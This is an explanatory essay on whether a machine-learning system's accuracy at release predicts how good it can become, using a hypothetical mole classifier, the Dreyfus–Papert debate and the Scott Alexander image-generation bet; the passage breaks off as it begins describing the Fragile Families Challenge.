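# Does a learning system's accuracy at release predict how good it will become?

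## What is being predicted, and from what

A machine-learning system learns from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. To build one that can tell a harmless mole from a melanoma, developers give a program thousands of photographs labeled with the right answers, and the program adjusts itself until its own answers mostly match the labels. The developers then measure its accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right, and at some point they release it. Many systems disappoint at release. Optimists say such a system will improve quickly as more data come in, while pessimists say it is already near its limit. Both tend to cite its accuracy at release.

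An imaginary classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, labels photographs of moles as harmless or suspicious. After learning from 20,000 photographs, it is right 80% of the time. Dermatologists looking at the same pictures are right 95% of the time. A system's **gap at release** is the difference between its score when it first comes out and a stated target. If the target here is the dermatologists' score, the gap is 15 points. What does that gap imply about the system's **ceiling**, the best score it can approach?

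The question has no answer until we specify what may change, because the ceiling depends on it. If only the number of photographs may grow, the classifier might approach 88%. If a larger model is allowed, it might reach 92%. If any method that anyone ever invents is allowed, the only limit is irreducible error, the mistakes no method could avoid because the photograph does not contain the answer. The gap between the classifier and people also depends on how both are tested and who the people are. A classifier fifteen points behind specialists might match family doctors. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as the joint product of a model, a version of a test and a way of running it, and asks for equal care in describing human baselines, including who the people were, how expert they were, what tools they used and how much time they had.

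### Learning curves, training curves and progress curves

People who argue about a system's future usually have some curve in mind, and often they have different ones.

A **learner** is a fixed learning method, in this case the recipe that turned 20,000 photographs into a classifier. Give the same learner 40,000 photographs and it produces another classifier, usually a better one. The **learning curve** plots accuracy or error on new cases against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average over many possible training sets of each size, since any single batch of photographs may be a lucky or an unlucky one. The score that one learner approaches as its data grow without bound is its limit performance. (The phrase has a rival use. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*,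 mention earlier work that applied it to the best score any learner could reach on the data.)

The **training curve** plots performance against training steps on a fixed dataset. The program works through its 20,000 photographs repeatedly, and each complete pass is an epoch. As Mohr and van Rijn stress, such a curve shows how much a learner can make of a fixed set of examples, however long the training lasts. When the curve goes flat, the developers know that further passes over these photographs are pointless, but they don't yet know what effect another 20,000 would have. The two curves look alike, and many researchers call both of them "learning curves", so they are easy to confuse.

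The **progress curve** plots the best score reached by successive systems against calendar time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for the AI company Anthropic, which shows the pretraining loss of its models falling over the years. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later stages of training. Successive models may differ in size, data and method at once, so the curve cannot show which of these caused the improvement. Costa tried to forecast AI progress from public records, but only seven of 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a measurement of how long a task they could complete. Costa notes that even a smooth line through those seven would not identify compute, algorithms or data as the cause. A progress curve also doesn't show whether individual learners keep improving.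 One for mole classifiers could rise for a decade even if every classifier on it had stopped improving long before.

Prediction is much easier on the training curve than on the other two. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, ran 23,788 small image-recognition trainings of at most 15 epochs each. From the first five epochs and four settings of each run, their predictor accounted for 92% to 99% of the variation in final accuracy. Several conditions made this easier. Five epochs are at least a third of each run, the dataset never changed, and the predictor had been trained on thousands of finished runs on the same task. Predictors moved to a different dataset still ranked the runs fairly well but got the absolute accuracies wrong. A buyer of the mole classifier wants the absolute accuracy and has no finished runs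 from which to learn to predict it.

### Routes to improvement

After release, the mole classifier could get better in three ways. Clinics could send back photographs with biopsy results, and the developer could retrain the same learner on the larger collection. The developer could keep the design but make the model bigger, with ten times as many adjustable numbers. Or the developer could replace it with one that uses a new method, such as a general vision model already trained on billions of other images. The product may keep its name throughout, and its users may never learn which change was made.

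This is why two people can disagree about whether "it has plateaued" and both be right. A plateau is a stretch of a curve with almost no improvement. The learner may have reached one, so that more photographs barely improve its accuracy, while the next method easily exceeds that accuracy.

Apple's voice assistant Siri is roughly such a case. In 2024 Apple demonstrated a more capable Siri, which it then failed to deliver. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, explained the failure to Ulanoff (2025) in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. Engineers had spent months improving a first architecture and concluded that they could "push and push and push and put in more time" and still fall short of the quality they wanted, so they moved to a second. In June 2026 Apple announced the next generation of Apple Intelligence, its family of AI features, on what it called a new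 architecture (Apple, 2026). The overhauled Siri, due that autumn, came out of a partnership with Google, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026).

A sceptic who judged early in 2025 that Siri's existing design was near its limit would have agreed with Apple's own engineers, but it would not have followed that Siri would stay about as good as it was. The example is a loose one because Apple published no learning curve. The evidence for the first architecture's limit is an executive's account, which concerns engineering effort more than data. It is also unclear whether Apple improved the system or replaced it. Federighi said in 2025 that the second architecture was not a fresh start, since the first had been about half of it. *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that a year later Mike Rockwell, who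 had taken over Siri, said Apple had torn it to the ground and rebuilt it.

### Level, slope and curvature

A single early score gives the level of accuracy, such as 80%. Two scores also show how much the system improved between them, and three can show whether the gains are shrinking. *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search using Performance Prediction* (2017) forecasts a network's final accuracy partly from the accuracies so far, the differences between them, and the differences between those differences.

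Outsiders often get only the level, which cannot settle which of two learners has the better prospects. Viering and Loog's review opens with a picture of two crossing curves, where the learner with the lower error on few examples has the higher error on many. The developer can find the slope without waiting for new data, by retraining the same learner on portions of the existing data. Suppose the makers of the mole classifier do this and get 70% from 5,000 photographs, 76% from 10,000 and 80% from the full 20,000. The first doubling added six points and the second added four, so accuracy is still rising but the gains are shrinking.

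If each doubling adds two points less than the one before, the next adds two, the one after adds none, and the classifier stops improving at 82%. If each gain is instead two thirds of the last, the remaining gains add up to eight points and its accuracy approaches 88%. If the apparent shrinkage was only measurement noise, and each further doubling adds another four points for a while, the classifier overtakes the dermatologists at the fourth doubling, with 320,000 photographs.

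The measured curvature of two points could well be noise. A test on 1,600 photographs measures an accuracy of 80% with a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of about one point. When scores have independent noise of equal size, a difference between two scores has twice the variance of one score, and a difference between two successive differences has six times the variance. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* for the errors a network makes on single training examples, but the same arithmetic holds for any such scores. For the mole classifier, the standard error is about 1.4 points for each slope and about 2.4 for the curvature, which is larger than the curvature itself. The developer can shrink these errors by using a larger test, or by testing all three versions on the same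 photographs so that some of the chance deviations cancel. Even then, the level is the most reliable of the three quantities, and the curvature, which bears most directly on the ceiling, is the least reliable.

### The release date

Developers choose when to release a system, so its accuracy at release depends partly on how long they wait. The mole classifier's developers could have released it after it had learned from 10,000 photographs, with 76% accuracy and a gap of 19 points, or waited until it had learned from 40,000. The learner and its limit performance would have been the same in either case.

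Robby Walker, a senior director at Apple, told the Siri department that the promised features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted by Willison (2025). Apple delayed the features, and Walker remarked that competitors might have launched them. If a less cautious company had owned the same software, the public would have seen a disappointing score at release.

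Waiting before release is common elsewhere in the industry. Companies with the most advanced models use them internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, as cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Release dates can also differ by region. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by four companies and considers why some models reached Europe late or never. But every week of delay is expensive, according to a passage that Willison (2026) posted, because developers recoup much of a model's cost in the few months after it comes out.

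If all makers of mole classifiers released at 80% accuracy, every product would have the same gap on its first day, whatever its ceiling. The score would show only that the ceiling was at least 80%. It would be more useful to know how much data each maker had needed to reach 80% and why each had stopped there. A classifier released because it had stopped improving probably has less room to improve than one released because its maker ran out of money.

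### Accuracy and error rate

Fifteen points is also an awkward way to express the gap, because it doesn't show how many more mistakes the classifier makes. Going from 60% to 80% accuracy halves the number of mistakes, and so does going from 98% to 99%, though the second gain looks much smaller. A classifier at 80% makes four times as many mistakes as dermatologists at 95%. With the same 15-point gap, a classifier at 84% makes sixteen times as many mistakes as experts at 99%.

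The choice of scale also affects the slope and curvature. Suppose that a line of systems starts at 60% accuracy and halves its errors every year. Its accuracy goes from 60% to 80, 90, 95 and 97.5%, so the yearly gains shrink from 20 points to 2.5. Progress appears to level off on a graph of accuracy, even though the error rate is still halving every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. On any scale with a fixed top, a well-funded line of models and a low-budget one must eventually converge, provided that both keep gaining computing power exponentially. If the same models are scored by the number of "nines" in their reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%), the better-funded line can keep increasing its lead forever.

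Accuracy distorts progress in a similar way at the bottom of the scale. A system that moves from 1% to 2% on a very hard test has doubled its successes, but the change is barely visible on a graph of accuracy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore assumes that scores rise roughly in line with ability in the middle of the range and flatten towards both ends. On tests that allow guessing, the lower flat part begins at the score that guessing would earn, which is 50% when there are two equally common answers. *Universal scaling law* (2026) handles both ends by replacing accuracy with the logarithm of a ratio, in which the share of right answers above a floor is divided by the share of wrong answers.

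None of these conversions eliminates slowdowns. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analyzed a public ranking of language models and found that diminishing returns were more evident in a statistical estimate of ability than in the average test score. Errors also can't keep halving once only the irreducible ones are left. But the scale changes how alarming the mole classifier's slowdown looks. Its gain in accuracy fell by a third, from six points with the first doubling of the data to four with the second. Its error rate went from 30% to 24% to 20%, so the first doubling removed a fifth of the mistakes and the second removed a sixth.

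## The inference from early failure and the inference from early success

Suppose the mole classifier keeps labeling one rare kind of melanoma as harmless. A pessimist concludes that it will never learn to recognize that kind. An optimist remembers that the version trained on 5,000 photographs made the same mistake with common melanomas, and expects the rare ones to follow. Behind these reactions lie two arguments that people have been making about computers since the 1950s. The argument from failure runs like this:

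1. The system fails at some task X.
2. The failure shows that its method lacks something X requires.
3. More of the same, such as more data or a larger model, cannot supply what is missing.
4. So the system's ceiling lies below X.

The argument from success runs like this:

1. The system has improved, and can now do things it could not do before.
2. The distance that remains is of the same kind as the distance already covered.
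3. So more of the same will cover it.

The conclusion of the argument from early failure follows from its premises, at least for the one method it concerns, so a critic must dispute a premise. The conclusion of the argument from early success can be false even when its premises are true, because a system can make the right kind of progress in ever smaller steps and never reach the goal. People who use either argument also tend to extend its conclusion from one method to every method that might replace it.

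### The first step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, organized the first international conference on machine translation in 1952 and later became one of the field's harshest critics. He called the inference from early success the "fallacy of the first step". People see a computer do something badly that they thought it could not do at all, and they assume that more engineering will make it do it well. He answered, according to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), that getting from nothing to a bad performance is usually a much smaller step than getting from a bad performance to a correct one.

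The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, took up the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his definition. People who commit the fallacy believe researchers are "inching along a continuum" that leads to AI, so they count even a trivial improvement as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress toward a moon landing.

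It is a good image because the monkey does get closer to the moon, and its altitude would rise steadily until the branches ran out. To predict where the monkey will stop, one has to look at the tree. But the image assumes what a critic of AI needs to prove, which is that the method can't reach the goal. We know that no tree reaches the moon, but in the 1960s nobody knew how far the programming methods of the day could go. Calling an argument a first step fallacy shows that its conclusion lacks support, but the conclusion may still be true, because early progress sometimes does lead to the goal.

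One reason the remaining problems might differ in kind from those already solved is that people, or learning programs, may have dealt with the easy cases first. This seems to have happened in machine translation. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) quotes Bar-Hillel's recollection that the field made so much progress in its first year that many workers thought a working system was just around the corner. They had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" left over were very hard. Similarly, the photographs that the mole classifier still gets wrong at 80% accuracy are the ones it did not learn to classify from 20,000 examples, so the next ten points of accuracy may well be harder to gain than the last ten.

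Even if the remaining distance is of the same kind, the system may not cover it. In 1965 Dreyfus asked whether AI was moving along a continuum like velocity, where progress gets harder and harder near the speed of light, or faced a break, like a man in a tree who reaches for the moon. On a continuum like velocity, every gain is of the same kind as the last, but there is still a limit. The mole classifier whose gains shrink by a third with each doubling of its data keeps improving in this way but never gets past 88%. The argument from success therefore also needs a premise about how fast the gains shrink.

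Mitchell's version of the fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence, meaning skill at one task, lies on a continuum with general intelligence. That is a bigger leap than going from 80% to 95% accuracy. Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3, each hailed as a step toward something much broader. A program that gets better at chess still only plays chess, so the premise that the remaining progress is of the same kind as the progress already made looks weak there. The premise is more plausible for a classifier that needs to do the same job more accurately, although the last few percentage points may require something new, such as the patient's history.

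Mitchell doubted that the deep-learning systems of 2021 understood the data they processed, but reported that AI researchers still disagreed about whether more layers and training data could produce such understanding. One can reject the argument from success in this way without adopting the argument from failure, which Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus accepted.

### Two critics who argued from failure

In 1960 Bar-Hillel published what he called a demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. In his central example, reproduced in Asia Times (2020), Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the text continues, "The box was in the pen." Human readers know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, so they take the pen to be a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. When colleagues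 suggested giving the machine the necessary knowledge, he replied that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite, because they infer new ones on the spot.

He had identified a real weakness in the programs of his day, which processed words and grammar but had no information about the sizes of things. But his conclusion covered every imaginable program, and his evidence was that nobody had yet imagined a suitable one. Today's language models routinely interpret sentences like his correctly.

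Dreyfus generalized the argument to most of AI. He surveyed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and reported a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". In 1956 a chess program written at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a reduced six-by-six board. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the most celebrated chess program, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, in 35 moves. By 1965 the only improvement Dreyfus could find was that programs could play on a full-sized board, though poorly. In translation, researchers quickly built a mechanical dictionary. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years, but programs still could not choose the right word from context. Pattern recognition fits this pattern less well, since Dreyfus admitted that it had never had any simple early successes.

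Dreyfus concluded that the areas of intelligent activity were discontinuous and that "the boundary is near". He thus extrapolated from early failure to all digital computers, although he mocked extrapolation from early success in the same paper. He wrote that significant developments in the hard areas would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort.

Dreyfus argued that people rely on a vague awareness of things outside the center of their attention, a sense of what is essential in a problem, and a tolerance for ambiguity that lets them act without settling every question first. Digital computers, he thought, could do none of this. He made the case at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and its reviewer in The New York Review of Books found a flaw that affects many arguments from failure. Solving a complex problem *is* telling the essential from the inessential, so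 saying that machines cannot do the latter only repeats that they cannot solve the problem, without explaining why. Perhaps no machine could have the experiences that people have while solving problems, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine would need them.

A useful diagnosis of a failure has to identify what the system lacks using evidence other than the failure itself. Suppose the mole classifier misses melanomas on dark skin, and its makers discover that only 50 of its 20,000 training photographs show dark skin. They can then expect more photographs of dark skin to help. But if it misses melanomas that a dermatologist recognizes only because they have grown since last year, no number of single photographs will help. You can't tell these two kinds of mistake apart from the accuracy score alone.

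### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long and often abusive memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He devoted a section to the claim of "success and subsequent stagnation", on which he thought the rest of Dreyfus's theory depended. His general complaint was that an onlooker can't judge the rate of progress just by watching, because it takes technical judgment to tell a difficulty that dooms an approach from one that every successful project meets.

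Part of the problem was that Dreyfus relied on old evidence. Most of the programs he discussed came from a 1963 anthology of the earliest work in the field. Someone who reads only about early programs will find early success and no later progress. Papert also thought that Dreyfus had mistaken faulty programs for faulty ideas. The early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs, so their defeats showed little about what a chess program could do.

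Papert's best example is a robot at MIT with an electronic eye and a mechanical hand. Dreyfus had observed that it took minutes to pick up a block, and he judged its prospects of playing ping-pong from that. Papert explained that the time depended mainly on the eye. The experimenters had deliberately chosen a slow one because it could look at any chosen point in a scene, while a television camera has to scan the whole scene, and this made programs easier to write and change. The time fell by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper was in press, but Papert thought this didn't matter either, since slightly different equipment could have cut it to a fraction of a second. The experimenters cared about how many milliseconds their algorithms took to analyze the data once it was in the computer.

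Papert thought that maturity, too, could be mistaken for stagnation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole airplanes, while later contributors might be metallurgists who could not build one. Nobody would measure the Wright brothers' achievement by the twelve seconds their Flyer stayed up. When a field shifts from building complete demonstrations to solving component problems, the demonstrations may stop improving for a while even though the field is still advancing.

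Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. When a newsletter reprinted the game under his remark, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the present and had made no prediction. His protest was partly fair, because the sentence was about the programs of 1965. But in the same paper he had used their weakness as evidence that a boundary was near, and their level at the time was not enough to support that conclusion.

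Greenblatt's program was less of a triumph than Papert made it sound. Bar-Hillel had used chess to illustrate the first step fallacy, arguing that six or seven good opening moves do not show that a computer can play the rest of the game. In 1967, after hearing Papert praise the program, he told an audience that he seemed to have been wrong. Later he went to MIT and played it himself. According to Forbes, it made every move by the book, within a second or so, until Bar-Hillel grew bored and played a tenth move that no expert would recommend. The program spent a minute and a half on its reply and blundered so badly that he was certain to win. The opening had tested only its ability to follow the book, which is a different skill from finding a reply to an unfamiliar position. The same program was therefore a counterexample to both the argument from failure and the argument from success.

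Papert's most lasting contribution is a distinction between four kinds of barrier:

- **Turing barriers** are absolute, because no finite machine could do the thing. (The name refers to Alan Turing, who proved that some problems have no general method of solution.)
- **Theory barriers** come from the present state of knowledge.
- **Economic barriers** arise when people have an idea but no money to carry it out.
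- **People barriers** arise when too few people have the talent and interest to do the work.

The mole classifier could be 80% accurate for any of these reasons. The photographs might not contain the answer, which would be a limit as absolute as Turing's. Perhaps nobody knows a better method, the developer can't afford more biopsies, or its two engineers have quit. Papert accused Dreyfus of ignoring even the size of the computers. If a program failed because its task exceeded the machine's capacity, one could still ask what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do.

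Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, conclude that Dreyfus kept mistaking theory barriers for Turing barriers. Computers have since beaten the world chess champion, produced useful translations and outdone people at many kinds of pattern recognition. Stager and Martinez add that if his critique had any validity, it was against the symbolic approach of his time, in which programmers wrote explicit rules. Dreyfus may have been largely right about the methods of 1965, which are the closest thing in this story to a fixed learner, but he was wrong about their successors. The optimists also forecast poorly. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

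### A bet on five pictures

Unlike Dreyfus and Papert, the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor agreed on what would count as progress, and in June 2022 they bet $100 on it. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. It could draw foxes, astronauts and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it was likely to put the lipstick on the astronaut. It lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to combine parts into a whole as the description specifies.

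Vitor argued from the failures that understanding such descriptions required "an actual internal world model", which systems like DALL-E lacked, and that solving the problem properly might be as hard as building a full human-level intelligence. Alexander expected the mistakes to disappear with a slightly better language model and a few months of research.

Alexander's reason was that later models had succeeded on most of the prompts that earlier ones failed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he took nine prompts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published in 2020 to show what the language model GPT-2 could not do. One described someone who grew up in Mykonos and left the model to fill in the language they spoke fluently, and GPT-2 wrote "Creole". Alexander gave the nine prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the grading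 was. He also tried questions of his own similar to the GPT-2 prompts, to check that OpenAI had not just patched Marcus's examples. He then gave the advanced version six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored it 4.5 out of 6.

Some of the remaining failures went away when he reworded the question. When he asked the model to continue a story in which someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, it put the keys in a purse. But when he asked directly where the keys were, it answered that they were on the table in the bar. A badly worded question can make a system look worse than it is, so even the premise that a system fails at X needs care.

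Marcus had inferred from GPT-2's failures that it was time to invest in different approaches. Alexander's results count against that inference for those particular failures. They do not show that size alone fixed the failures, since he described the newer model as bigger but did not separate the effect of size from that of other changes. He also granted that Marcus might be right that something deeper was missing. An improved version of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could avoid any particular blunder its critics pointed out and still have nothing like human intelligence.

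The bet, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, involved five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat;
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick;
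- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model then available and have it draw ten pictures of each scene. He would win if, for at least three of the five scenes, at least one picture was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes. Robots could replace the people in the scenes, because some models refused to draw people.

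| Date | Model | Score | Scenes passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 0/5 | none | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 1/5 | cat | Edwin Chen's team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 2/5 | cat, farmer | Edwin Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | about 3/5 | cat, farmer, llama | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5/5 | all | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

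Alexander had first graded the Imagen pictures in the September 2022 entry himself. He gave them 3/5 and declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, taking the result as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough for gains in compositionality. His readers objected that the pictures were not right. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, then had his professional graders judge them, and they passed only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, the robot did not look much like a farmer, and its basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won, and the bet stayed open.

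The scores in the table rise in a nearly straight line from 0 to 5, but the line may be partly due to differences between graders. Alexander's score for the Imagen pictures differed from that of Chen's team by two points out of five. The rise from 2/5 to 3/5 during 2024 coincides with a change of grader from Chen to Alexander, and could be due to that alone. The full rise from 0/5 to 5/5 is too large for differences between graders to explain.

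The winning rule also turns small changes in ability into large changes in score. Suppose a model's successes are independent. If it gets each scene right in one picture out of a hundred, it will win the bet less than 1% of the time. If it gets each scene right in one picture out of ten, it has a 65% chance of passing any given scene and a 77% chance of winning. Both models would sit near the bottom of a graph of accuracy. Google's Parti, another model that Alexander tried in September 2022, passed two scenes by his count and got a third right in its eleventh picture, one more than the rule allowed. GPT-4o's win depended less on luck, since Alexander reports that it produced all its winning pictures on the first try.

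### What the winner had shown

Alexander then gave GPT-4o a harder scene. A fox wearing lipstick holds a red basketball under its arm and reads a newspaper whose headline announces that Alexander has won his bet, while a raven with a key in its mouth sits on the fox's shoulder. The model could not get it quite right. Alexander compared it to a person who hears a long instruction once and loses track of part of it. He expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check the description and continue. He did not say whether such planning would emerge from more training or developers would have to add it by hand.

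Marcus replied at once in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but denied that success on five prompts showed that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer could have trained a model on many similar scenes without solving the general problem. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row, and within an hour he had half a dozen such failures.

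Marcus is right that five passes do not establish mastery, and Alexander's own fox example supports this point. The simplest version of the worry about training data, that the model had memorized the five published scenes, is weaker. Marcus also tried a new scene, in which a scientist at a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee, and reported that GPT-4o got it right and was markedly better than DALL-E 2. A model that had only memorized the published scenes should have failed this one.

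Marcus then argued from failure himself. He predicted that people would still easily find counterexamples in late 2027 because of the inherent limitations of large language models. But any imperfect system has counterexamples, so their existence is weak evidence of a ceiling on how good it can become. Repeating his hour of searching with each new model would be more informative, because it would show whether failures were getting harder to find.

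The bet had another limitation, which better prompts would not have fixed. It called for the best model available in June 2025, regardless of who made it or how it worked, so the table is a progress curve, a record of successive systems from two companies. Alexander and Vitor disagreed about something narrower. Vitor thought that systems like DALL-E lacked a necessary ingredient, and other commenters said that success would take an entirely new paradigm. Alexander had predicted a successor that would be "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". Under the bet's terms, Alexander won whether or not GPT-4o fit that description. If GPT-4o was essentially a larger DALL-E 2, Vitor was wrong about the method. If it succeeded because it worked differently, he may have been right about DALL-E 2.

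Settling that disagreement would have required training DALL-E 2's design at several sizes and on several amounts of data. The same graders could then have scored every version on unpublished scenes, counting how many pictures out of a hundred were right. A rise from 1% to 3% to 9% would have been evidence against Vitor's premise that more of the same could not help. If the share had gone from 1% to 1.5% to 1.6%, Alexander would have needed to expect a change of method to remain optimistic. Predicting whether the gains will run out below the target requires knowing how fast accuracy rises with scale and something about where it will level off. Neither can be learned from a single score such as the 0/5 of June 2022 or the mole classifier's 80%.

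## What sets the ceiling

The mole classifier gets 20% of its photographs wrong. More training examples would fix some of these mistakes. Others would remain however many examples it had, either because its method makes poor use of them or because no method could classify those photographs correctly.

Suppose an all-knowing statistician split the 20 points as follows:

- **Reducible error**, 8 points, is the distance from the present 20% down to the 12% that the same learner would approach with unlimited photographs.
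- **Method error**, 9 points, is the distance from that 12% to the 3% of the best possible rule.
- **Irreducible error** is the remaining 3 points.

The three routes to improvement act on different parts of this total.

| Part of the error | More photographs | Larger model | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible, 8 points | shrinks towards zero | may shrink or grow | may shrink or grow |
| Method, 9 points | stays | often shrinks | can shrink towards zero |
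| Irreducible, 3 points | stays | stays | stays |

A larger model can increase the reducible error for a while, because it has more parameters to fit to the same photographs. No route in the table removes the last 3 points of error. The developer would have to change the inputs to do that, for instance by adding a photograph of the same mole from last year.

In practice the developer sees only the total error. A classifier with 15 points of irreducible error, 4 of method error and 1 of reducible error would also score 80%, but more photographs would barely improve it.

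### A learner that stops at two thirds

Viering and Loog describe a toy problem simple enough for us to calculate all three parts. Each case has one input, a number x that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The label is 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so at x = 0.9 nine cases in ten have the label 1. The learner is one-nearest-neighbor, which stores its training examples and gives each new case the label of the closest one. After n examples its expected error is

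1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

That comes to 50% after one example, about 34.4% after ten, and 33.3% in the limit. Mohr and van Rijn use "saturation point" for the amount of data beyond which a learner stays within some small distance of its limit performance. If that distance is one percentage point, this learner saturates at eleven examples.

The learner's error rate levels off at one third because it copies the label of a single example. Once the data are plentiful, the nearest stored example has almost the same x as the new case, but its label was drawn independently. The two labels disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), which averages one third over all values of x. The best possible rule answers 1 whenever x is above one half, regardless of any individual example's label. Its probability of error is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which averages 25%.

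After ten examples, the learner's error of 34.4% consists of 25 points of irreducible error, 8.3 of method error and only 1 of reducible error. More data could lower the error by only about one point, but a better method could lower it by about eight. Even a small change of method helps. A learner that takes a vote among the three nearest examples has a limiting error of 30%, and with five neighbors it is about 28.6%.

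The same review describes a second problem for the same learner, in which the two classes are equally common and lie far apart. The learner errs only if every training example came from the wrong class, so its error is 1/2 after one example, 1/4 after two, and 1/2ⁿ after n. Its accuracy starts at exactly 50% in both problems, but it approaches 100% in this one and can never exceed two thirds in the earlier, noisy one. The problems can't be told apart by accuracy after one example, but they nearly can after three, when the error is 39% in the noisy problem and 12.5% in this one.

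### Wrong labels and human scores

Test scores can stop rising because the learner has reached its best achievable performance, because only irreducible error is left, or because some of the test's official answers are wrong.

If 5% of the labels in the mole test are wrong, a flawless classifier will score 95%. The dermatologists also scored 95%, so they may have made no mistakes. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would score about 77%, losing three points rather than five, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels. To score above 95%, a classifier would have to reproduce some of the labelers' errors, which it could do if the same people labeled its training photographs.

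Wrong labels are common in well-known tests. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a paper on choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word, collects several cases. In CoNLL-2003, a standard test of finding names in news text, researchers found that the rate of wrong labels was comparable to the error rate of the best models. At that point, a further gain may be real or may come from imitating the labelers. Other research found that label errors can change the ranking of models. These errors matter little while models are weak, but the best language models now choose the right meaning of a word more than nine times in ten.

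Errors also spread when developers build new tests from old ones. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found that tests derived from it had between 1.7 and 5.8 times its rate of wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into later tests whose makers had assumed the old answers were correct. It also found questions with no single best answer, such as those with duplicate options. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports many errors and ambiguities in two tests of translating sentences into formal logic. It also cautions that correcting labels is partly subjective and leaves mistakes of its own, which applies to all such audits.

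Human performance, unlike the other three, is not a limit in itself. A classifier can outdo dermatologists when they overlook information in the photograph. Similarly, in the labeling of ImageNet itself, a language model working alone was more accurate than crowd workers without substantial training or expertise. People can also outdo any photograph-based classifier if they can examine the patient. Human performance becomes a ceiling only when the test treats people's opinions as the correct answers. For example, if a dermatologist's verdict counted as the truth, a classifier would lose points for spotting melanomas the dermatologist had missed.

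### A contest that nobody won by much

On some tasks every method does badly. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that tested how well anyone could predict what would happen to a child and its family.

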